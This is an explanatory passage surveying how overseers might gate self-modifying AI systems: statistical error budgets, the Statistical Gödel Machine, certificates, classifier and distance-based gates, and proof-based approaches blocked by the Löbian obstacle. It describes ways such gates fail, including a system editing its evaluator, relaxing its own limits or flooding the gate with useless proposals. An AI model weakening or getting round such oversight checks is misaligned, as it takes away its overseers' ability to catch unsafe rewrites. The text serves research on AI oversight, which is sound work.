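An *error budget* is the total chance of a wrong acceptance that the overseer is willing to tolerate over the system's life, such as 5%. Each test gets a share. If the overseer knows there will be ten rewrites, each can have 0.5%. If nobody knows how many there will be, the shares have to shrink fast enough that their sum stays within the budget however long the series gets. One way is to give the k-th rewrite

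α_k = 0.05 / (k(k + 1))

The shares never add up to more than 0.05, because 1/(k(k + 1)) equals 1/k − 1/(k + 1) and each subtracted term in the sum cancels the next added one.

For the maintenance agent, the overseer wants evidence that each new version makes wrongful deletions in fewer than 1 in 1,000 jobs. With no failures allowed, the number of clean jobs is ln α_k / ln 0.999:

| Rewrite | Share of the budget | Clean jobs needed | Chance that a version with 1 failure in 10,000 jobs passes |
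|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 2.5% | about 3,700 | 69% |
| 10th | 0.045% | about 7,700 | 46% |
| 100th | 0.0005% | about 12,200 | 29% |

The number of jobs grows slowly, and the hundredth rewrite needs only about three times as many as the first. The last column is more worrying, because the gate rejects good versions increasingly often. Allowing a few failures helps. For the tenth rewrite, a test of about 12,200 jobs that allows two failures has the same error rate, and the better version passes it 88% of the time.

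This schedule is only one example, and any series of shares that adds up to no more than the budget will work. Equal shares for ten rewrites require about 5,300 clean jobs each, or 53,000 altogether, compared with 62,500 under the shrinking schedule. But equal shares leave no budget for an eleventh rewrite. If the overseer then grants another 5%, the limit over the system's life is no longer 5%.

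Every test uses up its share, even if it ends in rejection, so a system that proposes many useless rewrites makes it harder for a later, useful one to pass. This may happen unintentionally, because language models can produce proposals much faster than anyone can test them.

### The Statistical Gödel Machine

Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *SGM*, replaced the proof that a Gödel machine requires with a statistical test and an error budget. Their Statistical Gödel Machine works as follows:

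1. A proposer suggests a change to the current version.
2. A short screening test compares the two. A candidate that shows no promise goes no further and uses none of the budget.
3. The gate fixes the candidate, the test and its share of the budget before it draws any new data.
4. The gate runs both versions on the same fresh examples and records where they differ.
5. It accepts the candidate only if the results rule out, at the chosen error level, that the candidate is no better than the current version.
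6. It records the share as spent, and the next proposal starts from whichever version is now in force.

The proposer may be any program, including a language model that learns from past rejections, but the checks have to run in a protected layer that the proposer can't change. If the system can edit the evaluator or has already seen the confirmation data, careful accounting won't make the results valid.

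The first version of the design fixed the number of rounds, B, in advance and gave round t a share of δ/(t × H_B), where δ is the total budget and H_B is 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/B. A variant counted only the rounds that reached confirmation, so hopeless proposals no longer reduced the share for promising ones. The design in the revised paper also counts confirmations, but it uses the schedule in the table above, which doesn't require fixing their number in advance.

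One of the tests works like a series of bets. The gate starts with one unit of money and stakes 20% of what it has on each comparison. Its money is multiplied by 1.2 if the candidate does better and by 0.8 if it does worse. The gate accepts the candidate if the money reaches 1/α. When the candidate is no better, the money doesn't grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 1/α is at most α. With a budget of 5%, the first rewrite has to reach 40 units, which takes 21 comparisons even if the candidate wins them all. The tenth has to reach 2,200 units, which takes at least 43.

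In the first version of the paper, the betting tests carried money over from one rewrite to the next, so a bad rewrite could have passed by using the winnings from a good one. In the revised version, the tests start again from one unit of money for each rewrite.

Wu and colleagues tried the gate on a program that chose its own settings for calculating integrals. At one accuracy target, a system that adopted every rewrite that passed screening wrongly accepted at least one in 76.5% of 2,000 runs. Adding a confirmation test eliminated these errors but required about nine times as many comparisons. Confirming each rewrite at a flat 5%, without a shared budget, also produced no errors and used slightly fewer comparisons, so the improvement came from the confirmation test and the budget added nothing measurable.

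In a simulation with 40 proposals per run, flat 5% tests led to a wrong acceptance in 3.4% to 4% of runs, and the shared budget cut this to between 0.15% and 0.2%. Nearly all of the avoided errors were acceptances of rewrites that had no effect. The stricter budget also blocked useful rewrites. When the available improvements were small, it accepted an average of 0.32 useful rewrites per run, while the flat tests accepted 1.30.

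Part of the problem was the size of the bets. A candidate that wins 55% of comparisons is an improvement, but repeated bets of 20% on it very slowly lose money. At the tenth confirmation, with at most 512 comparisons, the gate would accept such a candidate only 4.6% of the time. No test with the same error level and number of comparisons could accept it more than 14.6% of the time, so better statistics alone would not fix the problem.

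The researchers also ran the whole procedure on a neural network learning to recognise images in 100 categories. The system tried different learning rates, picked the best result and sent it to the gate, which compared it with the current network on 25,000 randomly drawn images. The first candidate was right where the current network was wrong 3,941 times, and the reverse happened 954 times, so the gate accepted it. The second candidate had scored 0.43 percentage points higher during development, but at the gate the same counts were 401 and 405, so the gate rejected it and kept the first candidate.

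This shows that the procedure runs from end to end, but two decisions are too few to show how often it errs over a long series. The revised paper also scales back earlier results. The first version reported an accepted gain of 5.5 percentage points on another image benchmark, and the revised one puts the properly paired gain at 1.5. It no longer counts two other acceptances, because the published bounds did not support them. The practical lesson for an overseer is to have a program apply the acceptance rule and store the raw comparisons, so that someone else can repeat the calculation.

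The test measures improvement only on a chosen target, so a rewrite that passes could still make other behaviour worse. If the target for the maintenance agent is jobs finished per hour, replacing rule A with rule B would pass easily. To catch wrongful deletions, the overseer would have to include them in the target or test for them separately, and even then a rare disaster may not show up in an average.

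Budgets of this kind can also stop improvement. Wu and colleagues proved that if the evidence each test can gather is bounded and the shares of the budget add up to a finite total, the gate will almost certainly accept only finitely many rewrites. They connect this result to research on approving updates to medical software, where Feng, Emerson and Simon (2021) had studied a similar loss of power. The theorem doesn't establish when the acceptances stop. For tests with 512 comparisons, the upper bound on the expected number of acceptances is 2^512 times the budget, which is far too large to be useful in practice. Gathering more evidence for later rewrites can prevent acceptances from stopping.

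### Certificates for a system that makes its own data

Standard statistical guarantees assume that the data come from outside the system being tested. A self-modifying agent may break this assumption by generating its own training examples, writing its own tests and changing the tasks it meets later. Sengupta (2026) points out in *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* that the guarantee may still hold in this case, but nobody has shown that it does.

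Sengupta's system, SEA, keeps the language model fixed and lets the agent change its harness and a small component that chooses among written strategy hints. SEA records each decision in a *certificate*, which gives the result and the amount of error budget used. The certificates are *anytime-valid*, as is the betting test above, so the gate can check the results after every comparison and stop whenever it has enough evidence. An ordinary test loses its stated error rate when used this way.

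For a change to the harness, the gate runs the old and new versions side by side on the same tasks. It then calculates

certified gain = G − ε × D

Here G is a cautious lower estimate of the average improvement, and D measures how far the new version's scores have moved from the old one's. ε measures how strongly a change in the agent alters the data it later receives. For example, an agent that deletes more folders will face different jobs next month. The gate accepts the rewrite if the certified gain is no worse than a small tolerated loss, and otherwise keeps the old version. Any tolerance above zero allows small losses to accumulate over many rewrites.

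The decision can depend heavily on ε. Suppose G is 0.03 and D is 0.10, with no tolerated loss. If ε is 0.2, the certified gain is 0.01 and the gate accepts the rewrite. If ε is 0.5, the gain is −0.02 and the gate rejects it. But the designer supplies ε, and Sengupta acknowledges that nobody can estimate it during operation with a guarantee of its own.

Sengupta acknowledges that the combined method has not been proved safe, although each statistical component comes from published work with its own proof. In particular, it is not known whether the limit on total error still holds when the system itself chooses the proposals and each accepted rewrite changes the data. The correction for a drifting baseline comes from research on changes from outside the system, so here it is only a cautious rule of thumb.

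Sengupta also warns that a natural budget schedule for an endless series, δ/(2k × (log(k + 1))²), exceeds the budget. Its terms add up to about 1.69δ, so a nominal 5% limit would really be 8.5%. Replacing the 2 with about 3.39 keeps the total within δ.

The gate has had little practical success so far. In a run on 52 software repair tasks with no other component active, it accepted no rewrites. One round with the gate took about 90 minutes, compared with about 7 for the other scheduled components combined, so Sengupta switched it off in the full experiments, which therefore don't test it.

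The agent solved 36 tasks in the run where the gate accepted no rewrites, and 29 in a control run. Sengupta attributes the difference to luck, since the agent was in the control configuration both times. If luck can account for seven tasks, it could also account for the gain of five that Sengupta credits to the full system.

A simpler check in SEA did prove useful. It caught a repair that didn't work at all, and it didn't need sophisticated statistics to do so. About half of the agent's proposed edits failed to apply to the files, and the cause seemed to be formatting marks that the model had copied along with the code. The system tried removing the marks on 34 recorded failures. This fixed none of them, because the edits were meant to change code that an earlier edit had already replaced.

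### Can a classifier serve as a gate indefinitely?

Testing every rewrite thoroughly takes a lot of resources, so an overseer may prefer to train a classifier to predict whether each rewrite is safe. *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* (Scrivens, 2026) argues that such a classifier can't work indefinitely.

Let δ_n be the chance that the gate accepts the n-th rewrite if it is unsafe, and g_n the chance that it accepts the rewrite if it is safe. Scrivens sets two conditions:

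- The sum of all the δ_n must be finite, so that the total risk stays bounded.
- The sum of all the g_n must be infinite, so that the gate never effectively stops accepting improvements.

A gate can meet the first condition by rejecting everything or the second by accepting everything, so the question is whether a classifier can meet both.

The argument assumes that safe and unsafe rewrites overlap. Precisely, if a set of observations has no chance of coming from an unsafe rewrite, it has no chance of coming from a safe one either. A classifier that never accepts an unsafe rewrite must then reject all the safe ones too. More generally, a standard inequality gives

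g_n ≤ C × δ_n^β

where C is a constant that depends on how different the two groups look, and β is between 0 and 1. As the gate gets stricter with unsafe rewrites, it has to accept fewer safe ones.

Suppose the overseer makes δ_n shrink like 1/n². If β is 0.75, g_n is at most a constant times 1/n^1.5, and these terms have a finite sum. The theorem covers every schedule in which δ_n shrinks at least as fast as 1/n^p for some p above 1, provided the two groups are similar enough for a suitable β to exist. On these schedules, bounding the risk also limits the gate to accepting a finite expected number of improvements.

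With some slower schedules, such as δ_n shrinking like 1/(n × (log n)²), a classifier can in principle meet both conditions. Sengupta uses essentially this schedule, so the theorem doesn't rule out what that gate is meant to achieve.

Scrivens's second result is more useful to an overseer because it covers any finite number of rewrites. Suppose the classifier gives each rewrite a score, and the scores of safe and unsafe rewrites form two bell curves one standard deviation apart. The best possible classifier then faces this trade-off:

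| Unsafe rewrites accepted | Safe rewrites accepted |
|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 26% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.8% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.009% |

At the strictest of these levels, a classifier that judged a million safe rewrites would accept about 87 of them.

These limits depend on how much evidence the gate has, and the overseer can get more by running the new version. With 25 independent measurements of the same quality for each rewrite, the curves are effectively five standard deviations apart. The gate can then accept about 60% of safe rewrites while accepting only one in a million unsafe rewrites. The theorem assumes that the difference between the two groups stays bounded forever, so it doesn't apply to a gate that tests later rewrites more and more thoroughly. The first table in this section shows that the number of extra jobs needn't be large.

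The theorem also assumes that the system changes continuous quantities such as weights. Scrivens lists discrete changes among the cases the theorem may not cover, and edits to prompts and code are discrete. The result is therefore a serious objection to relying indefinitely on a classifier that is based on weights and uses little compute. It doesn't establish the same limit for an agent that rewrites its instructions, and it is not an argument against testing.

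### The classifier experiments

A companion paper, *Empirical Validation of the Classification–Verification Dichotomy for AI Safety Gates* (Scrivens, 2026), reports experiments with 18 classifier configurations. The main system was a 240-parameter neural network that steered a simulated robot around obstacles. Random changes to the network stood in for rewrites, and about 19% of them left it safe.

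Three of the 18 configurations were purpose-built gates. Scrivens trained the first once and never retrained it, and it accepted 37% of unsafe changes on average. The second was retrained every 50 steps and rejected everything after step 42. The third combined a safety rule with a boundary that it adjusted as it ran, and accepted 9% of unsafe changes but only 5% of safe ones. The other 15 configurations used common methods with different descriptions of the network. The most powerful classifier labelled all its training examples correctly but accepted about a quarter of unsafe changes in the test.

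All 18 failed the two conditions. These results show that it is hard to recognise an unsafe network from its weights, but they are weaker evidence for the theorem than they appear. A classifier with a fixed threshold has a roughly constant error rate, which adds up to infinity over an unlimited number of rewrites. It would therefore fail the first condition even if it made only one mistake in a billion.

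A more revealing comparison used three gates based on *safe reinforcement learning*, a field that trains agents by trial and error under safety constraints. Each gate ran the changed network in simulation before deciding. The table shows the sums of δ_n and g_n over 200 steps:

| Gate | Short simulation: unsafe / safe | Full simulation: unsafe / safe |
|---|---|---|
| Constrained policy optimisation | 17 / 49 | 0 / 37 |
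| Lyapunov-style stability check | 34 / 108 | 52 / 37 |
| Safety shield | 54 / 146 | 0 / 78 |

All three gates accepted unsafe changes when they used short simulations, but two of them accepted none when they used full simulations. Scrivens discounts this result because those two gates were in effect running the same test that defined safety in the experiment. That is a fair objection about time, since the full test took far longer than inspecting the weights. But the result also confirms that the gates are limited by the evidence they get, and that more evidence can reduce this limit.

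### Accepting only changes close to a safe version

Scrivens proposes replacing the classifier with a proof that every version within a certain distance of a safe one is also safe. Let θ₀ be the weights of a version that has passed a thorough check, and m its *safety margin*, such as the smallest gap between the robot and any obstacle. Let L be a *Lipschitz constant*, a limit on how much the behaviour can change for each unit of change in the weights. The gate accepts new weights θ if

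|θ − θ₀| < r, where r = m/L

If the robot never comes closer than 0.3 metres to an obstacle, and a unit of change in the weights can shift its path by at most 40 metres, any change smaller than 0.3/40 = 0.0075 is safe. The gate only has to measure how far the new weights are from θ₀. The accepted versions form a ball around θ₀, so Scrivens calls the gate a *ball verifier*.

The theorem about classifiers doesn't apply to the rule of accepting whatever lies inside the ball, even though this is also a yes-or-no rule based on the weights. The ball contains safe versions and no unsafe ones, which makes the theorem's overlap assumption false for any gate that can measure the distance. Whether the theorem applies to a gate therefore depends on whether the gate can identify a region free of unsafe versions. A proof is one way to identify such a region.

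In the main robot experiment, the ball verifier accepted all 500 proposed changes, and none was unsafe. But these changes were about 30 times smaller than those in the classifier test. Since every change was inside the ball, a gate that accepted everything would have got the same score. When the changes were as large as those in the classifier test, the ball verifier accepted fewer than one in a million.

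Using a proved value of L instead of an estimate also makes the ball much smaller. For the largest robot network, with 17,408 parameters, the radius was about 0.024 with the estimate and 0.00003 with the proved value. The proof covers a fixed set of start and target positions, so even this guarantee doesn't extend to a room with the obstacles in different places.

A system that stays inside one small ball can't improve much, so Scrivens chains balls together. When the system nears the edge, the overseer thoroughly checks the latest version and draws a new ball around it. In a simulated robot arm, ten balls let the system move about 17 times the first ball's radius. The method reduces testing but doesn't eliminate it, because each new ball requires another thorough check.

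The balls also shrink if improvement moves the system towards danger. In a version of the arm task with obstacles, the margin fell from 0.046 to 0.001 over ten balls in one run. In one of five repetitions, the gate accepted six unsafe changes out of 400 checks. These errors were possible because the experiment used estimates of L, and a correct value would have ruled them out.

### What the distance rule shows about large models

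Checks on large language models depend entirely on such estimates. Scrivens tested the ball verifier on GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, by changing 147,456 added parameters. All 50 changes tested inside the ball were safe, but so were 92 of the 100 tested outside it. "Safe" meant only that the model's *perplexity*, a measure of how badly it predicts text, did not double. A model could pass this test after becoming much more willing to help with crimes, because it could still predict ordinary text well.

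A larger experiment trained added parameters in Qwen2.5-7B, a 7.6-billion-parameter model, over 200 steps, using ten harmful requests as the safety check. The ball verifier accepted 158 steps without running the check, and the model passed it at each of the other 42. The claim of no detected violations is therefore less impressive than it sounds, because the method saves time by not testing most of the versions it accepts.

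Scrivens then expanded the check to 50 requests. The ball verifier accepted almost as many steps as before, but the model failed 20 of the 49 checks, and the final model did not count as safe. Scrivens takes the similar acceptance rate as a sign that the mechanism works with any safety check. An overseer should instead conclude that a version's closeness to its predecessor is only as reassuring as the check on that predecessor.

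A small change in a language model's weights can also change its behaviour substantially, because a slight shift in word probabilities can be enough to change the first word of an answer from a refusal to an agreement. A useful proof would therefore have to bound what the model does over a whole task. Scrivens proved that finite bounds exist for the kind of network and training used here, but computing usable ones for large models remains an open problem.

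Rewrites of text and code have no obvious measure of distance. The maintenance agent can replace rule A with rule B by deleting a few words from its instructions, while a complete rewording of the same instructions might change nothing important. The proof about the delete command suits this agent better because it limits what the agent can do, rather than how far it can change.

### When self-modification destroys the ability to learn

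A series of rewrites can leave a system worse off even if each one improves its test score. The system may become so flexible that it fits the test cases by chance, and its score is then a poor guide to how it will do on new cases. *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2025) works out when this can happen.

The *VC dimension* measures how flexible a family of yes-or-no predictors is. It is the largest number of examples that the family can label in every possible way. Suppose a learner separates points on a line with a polynomial, and may raise the degree whenever this improves its score. A polynomial of degree d can label d + 1 points in any way. If the degree can keep rising, the learner can eventually match any set of labels, including random ones.

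Wang and colleagues proved that reliable learning remains possible if and only if the family of all predictors the system could reach through its own rewrites has a finite VC dimension. "Reliable" means that a fixed amount of data is enough, with high probability, to get close to the best predictor in the family, whatever the data look like. Limiting each version separately is not enough, because many simple families can combine into a very flexible one.

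They also propose a gate with two requirements:

- The new version's error rate on a separate validation set must be lower than the old one's by at least 2ε + τ.
- The new version must belong to a family of limited VC dimension that somebody fixed before looking at the validation data.

Here ε is the largest likely difference between any measured error rate in the family and the true one. The margin includes 2ε because both measurements could be off by that much in opposite directions. Every accepted rewrite then reduces the true error rate by at least τ. If the error rate starts at 30%, the lowest possible rate is 10%, and τ is one percentage point, the gate can accept at most 20 rewrites.

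This gate can reuse the same validation set repeatedly without an error budget for each rewrite, because ε already covers every predictor in the family, including those the system hasn't yet proposed. This is an advantage over testing rewrites one at a time, but a large family requires a larger ε or more validation data.

There are about 10^5,000 possible harness edits of up to 1,000 tokens. This family is finite, so learning remains possible in principle. But by the standard bound for finite families, measuring all their error rates to within five percentage points with 95% confidence would take about 2.3 million validation jobs. Even then, a rewrite would have to cut the measured error rate by more than ten percentage points to pass. Testing only the edits the system proposes, with an error budget, requires far fewer jobs.

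The theorem concerns the worst case, and Wang and colleagues note that modern neural networks often learn well despite being far more flexible than such theory can justify. A system that crosses the boundary may therefore still learn, but its good results on past tests no longer come with this general guarantee. The proofs also assume that the data come independently from one unchanging source, which is rarely true of an agent whose actions affect its later work.

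Their guarantee also depends on the system being unable to change the gate. A system that accepts whatever raises its score has an incentive to relax the limit on flexibility, since a more flexible version will usually score higher. The designers could require every change to the gate to pass a second gate, but the second gate would need protection too. Wang and colleagues do not solve this regress, so for now the overseer has to keep the gate in the fixed layer.

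## Letting the system prove its own rewrites safe

The gates in the previous section need somebody to test or certify each rewrite. If rewrites come too fast for that, or are too complex for people to understand, the overseer could let the system make any rewrite that the system can prove is safe. A computer can check a proof quickly, even if the proof was very hard to find. But if the successor also reasons by proof, the system has to prove something about its own reasoning, and logic limits how far it can do that.

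### The Gödel machine

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) set out the best-known design of this kind. A Gödel machine starts with two programs. One does the machine's ordinary work, perhaps badly. The other, the *proof searcher*, looks for rewrites that it can prove to be improvements. A rewrite can replace any of the software, including the proof searcher.

The proof searcher works from axioms that describe the hardware, the environment, the machine's own starting code and the rewards it may receive. They also define a *utility function*, typically the total reward the machine can expect from now until the end of its life:

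u(s, Env) = E[r(now) + … + r(T) | s, Env]

Here, s is the state of the machine, Env is the state of its surroundings, r is the reward at each step and T is the last step.

The searcher runs many small programs that write proofs. These programs can extend a proof only by adding an axiom, applying a valid rule of inference, or recording what some part of the memory contains at a given moment. A proof can therefore contain a false line only if an axiom is false. Recording memory is useful because running a program is sometimes the quickest way to find out what it outputs.

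The machine switches to new code when it has proved that

u(s with switchbit = 1, Env) > u(s with switchbit = 0, Env)

The *switchbit* is a single bit of memory that determines whether the new code runs. The proof refers to a moment slightly in the future, because checking takes time. If that moment hasn't passed, the machine sets the bit to 1, waits, and hands control to the new code.

This condition compares what would happen from two states that differ in one bit. The right-hand side covers everything the machine might do if it kept its present code, including any better rewrite it would find later. Suppose switching now is worth 100 units of reward, and searching longer would lead to a rewrite worth 115. The inequality is then false, and the machine keeps searching. Schmidhuber concludes that any switch the machine makes is better than waiting for an alternative.

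Schmidhuber's theorem assumes that the axioms are consistent, but they also have to be true. A consistent set of axioms can still describe the environment wrongly, and the machine would then prove false claims about its rewrites.

A rewrite can be proved useful and still be unsafe. If the maintenance agent were a Gödel machine whose utility function counted only finished jobs, it could correctly prove that replacing rule A with rule B is an improvement. The overseer would have to include the harm from wrongful deletions in the utility function, or require a separate proof about those deletions.

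### Why nobody has built a full version

The proofs are easy in simple worlds. In Schmidhuber's example, a machine is still in a long set-up phase when it could be earning rewards by pressing a lever, and a short proof shows that it should switch. But for the maintenance agent, the axioms would have to describe the company's servers, its staff and a language model with billions of weights. Nobody knows how to prove from such a description that one prompt will earn more reward than another.

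The search is also far too slow. Schmidhuber's initial searcher divides its time among all possible proof-writing programs, and a program's share shrinks exponentially with its length. If the programming language has K instructions, a program of length l gets about K^−l of the time. In a language with 10 instructions, a program 20 instructions long gets one part in 10^20. Even if that program could write the proof in a microsecond, the search would take about three million years. Schmidhuber proved that the search is slower than the best proof-writing program by at most a constant factor, but in this example the factor is 10^20.

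A Gödel machine could in principle speed up its own searcher, but it would first have to find a proof that the change helps. It also has to ignore improvements whose benefit it can't prove.

Systems named after the Gödel machine, such as the Darwin Gödel Machine and the Statistical Gödel Machine, therefore use tests instead of proofs. *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (Wang, Piękos, Schmidhuber and colleagues) approximates the original design with coding agents and finds that an agent's score on coding benchmarks doesn't match its potential for further self-improvement. A benchmark score covers only the present version of an agent, while a Gödel machine's proof would also take later versions into account, because the machine's utility function covers everything they do.

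### Trusting a successor that reasons by the same rules

The other difficulty would remain even with better hardware and faster searching. Suppose a system acts only when it can prove the action is safe, and it is considering a successor that follows the same rule but finds proofs faster. The successor seems obviously acceptable. To confirm this, the system has to reason about the successor in general terms, because if it could work out what the successor would do in every situation, it would already be as capable as the successor.

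Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) named this kind of reasoning *Vingean reflection*, after the writer Vernor Vinge. MIRI's *New report* (2015) summarises their work on it. People reason like this too. The programmers of the chess computer Deep Blue couldn't predict its moves, or they would have been world-class players themselves, but they knew from its code that it was choosing moves to win.

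For the two provers, the general argument is that the successor will act only on proofs, and that whatever it proves is true. Both versions use the same rules, so to accept this argument, the system must also accept that whatever the system itself proves is true. A theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955 prevents it from doing so.

Let T be the system's axioms and rules of proof, including basic arithmetic, and let □φ mean "T proves φ". Löb's theorem is:

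If T proves (□φ → φ), then T proves φ.

T can therefore prove "if I prove φ, then φ is true" only for statements that it can prove anyway. The theorem follows from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, according to which no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency:

1. Suppose T proves □φ → φ.
2. Add ¬φ to T as an extra axiom. The enlarged system proves ¬□φ, which means that T does not prove φ.
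3. Adding ¬φ causes a contradiction exactly when T proves φ. The enlarged system has therefore proved its own consistency.
4. By Gödel's theorem, the enlarged system must be inconsistent, so T proves φ.

The *Löbian obstacle* is what happens when the system tries to approve its successor:

1. The successor's code shows that if it takes an action a, then □safe(a).
2. To conclude that a is safe, the system needs □safe(a) → safe(a), and it needs this for every action the successor might take.
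3. By Löb's theorem, T proves this for a particular action only if it already proves that the action is safe.

The system would have to prove every future action safe in advance, which is the work it was meant to leave to the successor. Adding an axiom stating that all of the system's proofs are sound, including those that use the axiom itself, would be worse because, by Löb's theorem, the system could then prove that every action is safe, including wiping the company's servers.

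### Too little trust and too much

*Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) studies the obstacle in a design much like the Gödel machine. The agent has a *fallback policy*, a safe default such as doing nothing. An untrusted component called the suggester may propose a different action, but it must prove that the action's expected utility is at least as high as the default's. A checker examines the proof, and the agent uses the default if the proof fails.

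Now suppose the proposed action is to become a new agent of the same design, with a default at least as good as the old one. With only the axioms of standard set theory, the agent can't prove that the new agent will do at least as well as the new default, because it can't show that the new agent's proofs will be true. It therefore can't justify even an obviously harmless rewrite. Adding the axiom that its own proofs are true lets it justify the rewrite, but also lets it prove that every possible action is at least as good as the new default, which would make that default the worst possible policy.

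The *procrastination paradox* illustrates the danger of an agent trusting its later versions' proofs too much. Suppose an agent's only goal is that somebody presses a button at some point, and it can either press the button now or wait. It reasons that if it waits, its next version will either press the button or have a proof that the button will be pressed later. The button gets pressed in both cases, so the agent concludes that it is fine to wait. Every later version reasons the same way, so nobody ever presses the button.

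An agent that can't trust its successor presses the button immediately, because it can't prove that waiting will work. The Löbian obstacle therefore blocks some bad rewrites as well as some good ones. Fallenstein and Soares report that almost the same paradox also arises in a system that Paul Christiano and colleagues designed to avoid the obstacle by using probabilities instead of proofs.

### Partial escapes

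Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described the obstacle in their 2013 paper *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*. A *tiling agent* can approve a successor built to the same pattern, which can approve another, and so on, like identical tiles across a floor.

The simplest solution is to give each successor a weaker proof system. Let T₀ be standard set theory, and let each T_{n+1} be T_n plus the axiom that whatever T_n proves is true. An agent that uses T₇ can trust a successor that uses T₆, which can trust one that uses T₅. This creates no contradiction because no system is used to prove its own soundness. But each rewrite leaves the agent able to prove less, and after seven it reaches T₀ and can't use this argument again.

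Yudkowsky and Herreshoff also found two ways to continue the sequence forever without letting proof strength fall below a chosen level. According to *Vingean Reflection*, a forum post on open problems in the field, one of them is vulnerable to the procrastination paradox, while the other, *parametric polymorphism*, avoids it. Its rules of proof contain an unspecified number κ. A version may rely on its successor's conclusions only with κ reduced by one, and not at all if κ is zero. Every version can use the same rules because κ is never given a specific value. Since κ might be zero, no version can justify leaving the whole task to the next. The drawback is that each version can accept its successor's conclusions only in a slightly weakened form.

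Fallenstein and Soares favour another endless sequence, in which each system proves that the next is right about a limited class of statements. These have the form "for every number of steps, a condition that a computer can check holds up to that point". This helps an overseer because many safety properties have this form, including "the agent never deletes anything without approval". Liveness properties, which require that something eventually happens, don't have this form. The button goal is a liveness property because it sets no deadline, so the usual argument for procrastination can't be made.

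Another approach is to make stronger assumptions. Fallenstein and Kumar (2015), in *Proof-producing reflection for HOL*, built the principle "if φ is provable, then φ" into HOL4, a program for writing and checking proofs. To do so, they had to assume the existence of a large cardinal, an infinite set so large that standard set theory can't prove there is one. Extending the method to a version of parametric polymorphism requires an infinite hierarchy of such assumptions. Many mathematicians are comfortable with large cardinals, but the system depends on an assumption it can't itself justify.

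Another option is to change the logic. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) derives Löb's theorem from three standard rules about knowledge or belief, together with self-referential sentences. A logic that avoids the obstacle must weaken at least one of these ingredients, and the paper proposes two such logics. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) instead gives up certainty and requires only approximate trust in a successor over a limited period.

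*Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of problems facing agents that are part of the world they reason about, notes that these results cover only limited kinds of agent, such as one that accepts any action good enough to meet a threshold. MIRI also thought it unlikely that real agents would base their behaviour entirely on proofs, and today's language model agents don't.

Critics of this research object that engineers routinely prove useful facts about programs despite the limits logicians have found. This is true for many rewrites. If a change makes the delete command refuse more requests, for example, the system can prove from the code that the change is safe, without trusting anyone's reasoning. The logicians' limits matter when the only reason to expect a successor to behave well is that it reasons well. An overseer may face more such cases as systems become more capable.

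### Keeping the proof checker outside the system

An overseer can avoid much of the problem by letting the system find proofs while a checker in the fixed layer judges each one as it arrives. The checker doesn't have to assume in advance that everything a successor will prove is true, because each finished proof establishes its own conclusion. The overseer does have to trust the checker's rules, but that is a human judgement that the system doesn't have to prove.

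*Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) argues that delegation is much harder if the second agent may act independently than if the first only has to approve particular actions. For a self-modifying machine, the easier option could mean restricting which parts of its code it may rewrite.

*A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* (Amin, 2026) describes a small system built on this principle. The system is an interpreter, a program that runs other programs, and those programs can change how it works. Anyone, including a language model, may propose a change, but must attach a proof that the change is a *conservative extension*, which roughly means that it adds new behaviour without altering what already worked. The proof checker Lean must confirm the proof.

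One proposal gave a meaning to expressions that begin with a number, so that (2 3 4) evaluates to 2 × 3 × 4 = 24. The expression (+ 1 2) still gives 3, so the system accepted the change. Another proposal would have doubled every numerical result. No valid proof exists for it, and Lean rejected it.

Programs can also change the rule for accepting changes, but only if a gate one level up approves. The proof checker stays fixed, so the chain of gates doesn't go on forever. For an agent, though, conservative extension is a very strict policy. It would rightly block a rewrite from rule A to rule B, but it would also block most repairs, because a repair changes existing behaviour. The overseer would need a policy that protects only the behaviour that matters.

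Amin's *climber*, documented on Reservoir's *climber* page, extends this idea to the rules of proof. A language model proposes new axioms, each with a proof that it is true, and Lean checks the proof. In one example, the enlarged system can prove that the original was consistent, which the original can't. This doesn't get around Gödel's theorem, since Lean is much stronger than either system. The example covers only a very simple logic and a single step of this kind, and it is easier than it sounds because the original system has no rules for reasoning about provability.

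The system can never improve an outside checker and has to wait for it to finish. These drawbacks are modest if the checker is small and fast. The larger problem is still finding properties that are worth proving and that somebody can state precisely.

### What if a program had chosen otherwise?

To decide whether to rewrite itself, a system has to compare what would happen if it did with what would happen if it didn't. This is difficult for a system that knows its own code, because a deterministic program has only one possible output in a given situation. If that output is "keep rule A", then supposing the system had chosen rule B is like supposing that 7 is even. Both are logically false. There is no possible world in which the system chooses rule B, so the closest-world account makes every conditional that starts from that choice automatically true. Conditionals with logically impossible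 conditions are called *logical counterfactuals*, and there is no generally accepted theory of them.

The *five-and-ten problem*, which *Embedded Agency* discusses, shows how this can lead to a bad decision. A program can take a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill, and it simply receives what it takes. It knows its own code and decides as follows:

1. Search through all proofs up to a certain length for a statement of the form "if I take the five, I get x, and if I take the ten, I get y".
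2. If there is a proof of such a statement with x greater than y, take the five.
3. Otherwise, take the ten.

This looks like a reasonable way to choose the larger amount. Let P be the statement "if I take the five, I get 5, and if I take the ten, I get 0". Suppose the program finds a proof of P. Because 5 is greater than 0, it takes the five and gets 5, so the first half of P is true. Since it doesn't take the ten, the condition in the second half is false, which makes the second half true as well. Therefore, if P is provable, P is true.

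The program's own proof system can carry out this reasoning, so it proves □P → P. By Löb's theorem, it then proves P. If the search is long enough, the program finds this proof and takes the five. (Because the search has a limit, the argument strictly needs a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length, which Andrew Critch published in 2016.)

"If I take the ten, I get 0" is true, but only because the program doesn't take the ten. The program's logic is valid, but it is a mistake to use an ordinary "if … then" to predict the result of a choice.

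One known repair is to make the program take an action immediately if it ever proves that it won't take that action. If the proof system is consistent, the program then can't prove that it will leave the ten. But this rule is dangerous for a maintenance agent, because if the agent ever proved that it would not delete the backups, it would delete them.

The Gödel machine avoids the problem differently. It compares two states that differ in the switchbit, and the axioms about the hardware determine what follows from each. The comparison is about what an edited machine would do, so it involves no contradiction, even if the bit's real value is already certain.

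### What an overseer can settle by editing a copy

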